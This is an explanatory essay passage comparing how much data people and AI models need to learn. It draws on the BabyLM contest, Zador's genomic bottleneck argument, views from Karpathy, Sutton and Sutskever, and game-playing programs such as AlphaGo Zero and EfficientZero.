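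Large models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The contest's organisers found that models trained on 100 million words do not do this reliably, and they cite earlier research which found that the circuits needed for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This makes it hard to compare people and models, because a language model needs a great deal of data before it can learn from a few examples, while a child seems to start with much of that ability.

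### What evolution could have supplied

One explanation is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Anthony Zador argued this in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Spiders hunt without being taught, and much of other animals' behavior also depends little on experience. He therefore compares training a neural network to evolution and individual learning combined, rather than to individual learning alone.

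The human genome's 750 megabytes, as calculated earlier, are far too few to list the brain's connections one by one. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, however, is large enough to list all of the worm's connections. The worm has about 7,000 connections among its 302 neurons, and identifying the target of each takes 9 bits, so the list would need about 63,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

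Cannell took the human genome's small size as a sign that people learn nearly all their mental procedures. Zador draws almost the opposite conclusion, because a small genome can still carry rules for wiring the brain and biases about what to learn. He calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful, because a short rule can't store details and has to capture patterns that hold in many situations.

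The genome can hold far less information than the brain's wiring, but more than a child's language experience provides. At 10 bits per word, the 100 million words in that experience carry about 10⁹ bits, a sixth of what the genome can hold. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but evolution could still have supplied as much information as the words do.

The part of the genome that distinguishes people from other apes may be much smaller. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, or about 9 megabytes at two bits each. Longer insertions and deletions add to that, but most of the differences probably have no effect. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak even when people raise them. If genes explain the difference, a few megabytes may be enough to change how well a brain learns. Developers would then need to build in only a few megabytes of information rather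 than a vast amount of knowledge, though they would still have to find the right information.

### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

In autumn 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this question with three prominent AI researchers, Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever.

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, described it as a crude substitute for evolution. A zebra runs soon after birth, so its brain must start with most of the necessary wiring. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but developers can start with text from the internet. On this view, the trillions of tokens used to train a model correspond to a child's experience plus that of its ancestors. By the estimate in Cotra's biological anchors report, evolution also used far more computation than any training run has.

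Karpathy distinguishes the facts a model absorbs during pretraining from the ability to learn and reason that it also develops, and he suspects that the facts sometimes hinder that ability. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for general patterns, while a model can often rely on what it has memorised. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a small core that can think and look things up.

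A calculation that Patel raised shows how little the weights retain of each token. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion sixteen-bit weights learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

Based on the key-value cache size given earlier, the same model stores about 330 kilobytes for every token in its prompt. This gives it a detailed record of what it has just read, but it loses the record when the conversation ends. The brain can turn such records into lasting knowledge. Zador and colleagues describe how the hippocampus can store an event after one or a few exposures and then replay it during sleep, while the cortex gradually learns from it. Most deployed models have no equivalent process, so unlike a doctor, they do not improve with each case.

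Sutton rejects the idea that imitating text gives a machine a good starting point. He argues that animals learn by acting and adjusting to what happens, without being shown the right answer, while a language model predicts what people would say and has no goal in the world by which to judge whether it was right. He wants systems that learn from their own actions throughout their lives. This would address the problem of lasting learning, but it does not by itself explain how a machine could learn from as few attempts as a person. Karpathy's zebra example is also a good reply to the idea that animals get most of their abilities from trial and error.

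Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn them from far fewer examples than models do, and apply what they learn more reliably in new situations. He infers that people have a better general learning procedure than current models have.

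His argument is strong against an inborn module for programming, but weaker against older inborn biases that also help people program. Evolution could have given people a sense of number, space and cause long before anyone wrote a program, and mathematicians use brain areas that deal with number and space. A student who starts programming at fifteen also has fifteen years of other experience.

A fairer comparison would use a machine that has had broad training too. In 2024 Google tested its Gemini 1.5 model on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Cannell gives a similar example from vision, in which networks first trained on unlabelled pictures matched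 trained people on ImageNet with about 100 labelled examples per category. After suitable training, a machine's data efficiency on a new task can approach a person's, at least when the task resembles what the machine has already learned.

### Practice in games

Games allow a more direct comparison because we can measure human and machine practice in the same units. Cannell estimated that a professional Go player plays about 4,000 games a year, or 40,000 in ten years of training. AlphaGo learned from about 40 million positions, which he converted to 400,000 games.

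He credited AlphaZero, from 2017, with only 40,000 games, and concluded that it had learned from as few games as a person. But the figures he gives for its training are about 100,000 updates on 4,000 positions each:

100,000 × 4,000 = 400 million positions ≈ 4 million games

That is a hundred times a professional's total and close to the 4.9 million games that DeepMind reported for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go by playing against itself.

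These programs also examined many more imagined positions per move than a person can. Cannell takes this as a sign that the brain learns more from each position it imagines. Even so, AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million games in about three days, so its poor data efficiency did not make it slower to train than a human professional.

Later programs needed much less real play. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program practised each video game for the equivalent of about 38 days. In 2021, EfficientZero played each of 26 Atari games for two hours, about 450 times less, and on average did better than human testers. It built a model of each game and used it to plan, and it reused its recorded play many times, so computation replaced most of the experience.

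Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned the video game Minecraft from recordings of human play and then practised only inside its own simulation of the game. It found diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts. A learned simulation can replace real practice, but mistakes are more likely to add up over a long task.

### Where the gap matters

How long a machine takes to learn depends on how much experience it needs and how fast it can get it. Suppose a person masters a skill in 1,000 attempts and a machine needs a million. In a simulator that runs a million attempts an hour, the machine learns the skill in one hour. If each attempt is a week-long experiment and the laboratory can run 100 at once, the machine needs 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years.

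Learning programming or mathematics is much like learning in a simulator. A machine can write a program and run tests on it, or write a proof and have another program check every line. It can also generate new problems when it runs out of old ones. The racing drone described earlier learned in simulation because crashes there do no damage.

Generated data are less reliable when nothing checks them. One BabyLM team made new sentences by recombining parts of existing ones. This helped when about half of the training text was artificial, but performance fell when artificial text made up most of it. The problem could become important for large models because developers can't count on adding ever more human text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, only about eight times what Qwen 3 was trained on.

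Physical work is harder to simulate because friction, soft materials and human reactions are difficult to reproduce accurately, and conditions differ from place to place. Zador and colleagues mention systems for reading medical images that do worse in a new hospital because the scanners and patients are different. A doctor who moved there would adjust after a while, but a system with fixed weights would not.

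Copies that share what each has learned can make up for some of this. A thousand robots in a thousand kitchens gather as much experience in one day as a single robot would in almost three years. This works only because kitchens are common. If a disease affects 200 people a year worldwide, a million copies of an AI doctor would see only 200 new cases a year between them. To treat it well, the AI would have to learn from those few cases as efficiently as a good doctor does, or already know enough about related diseases to need fewer of them.
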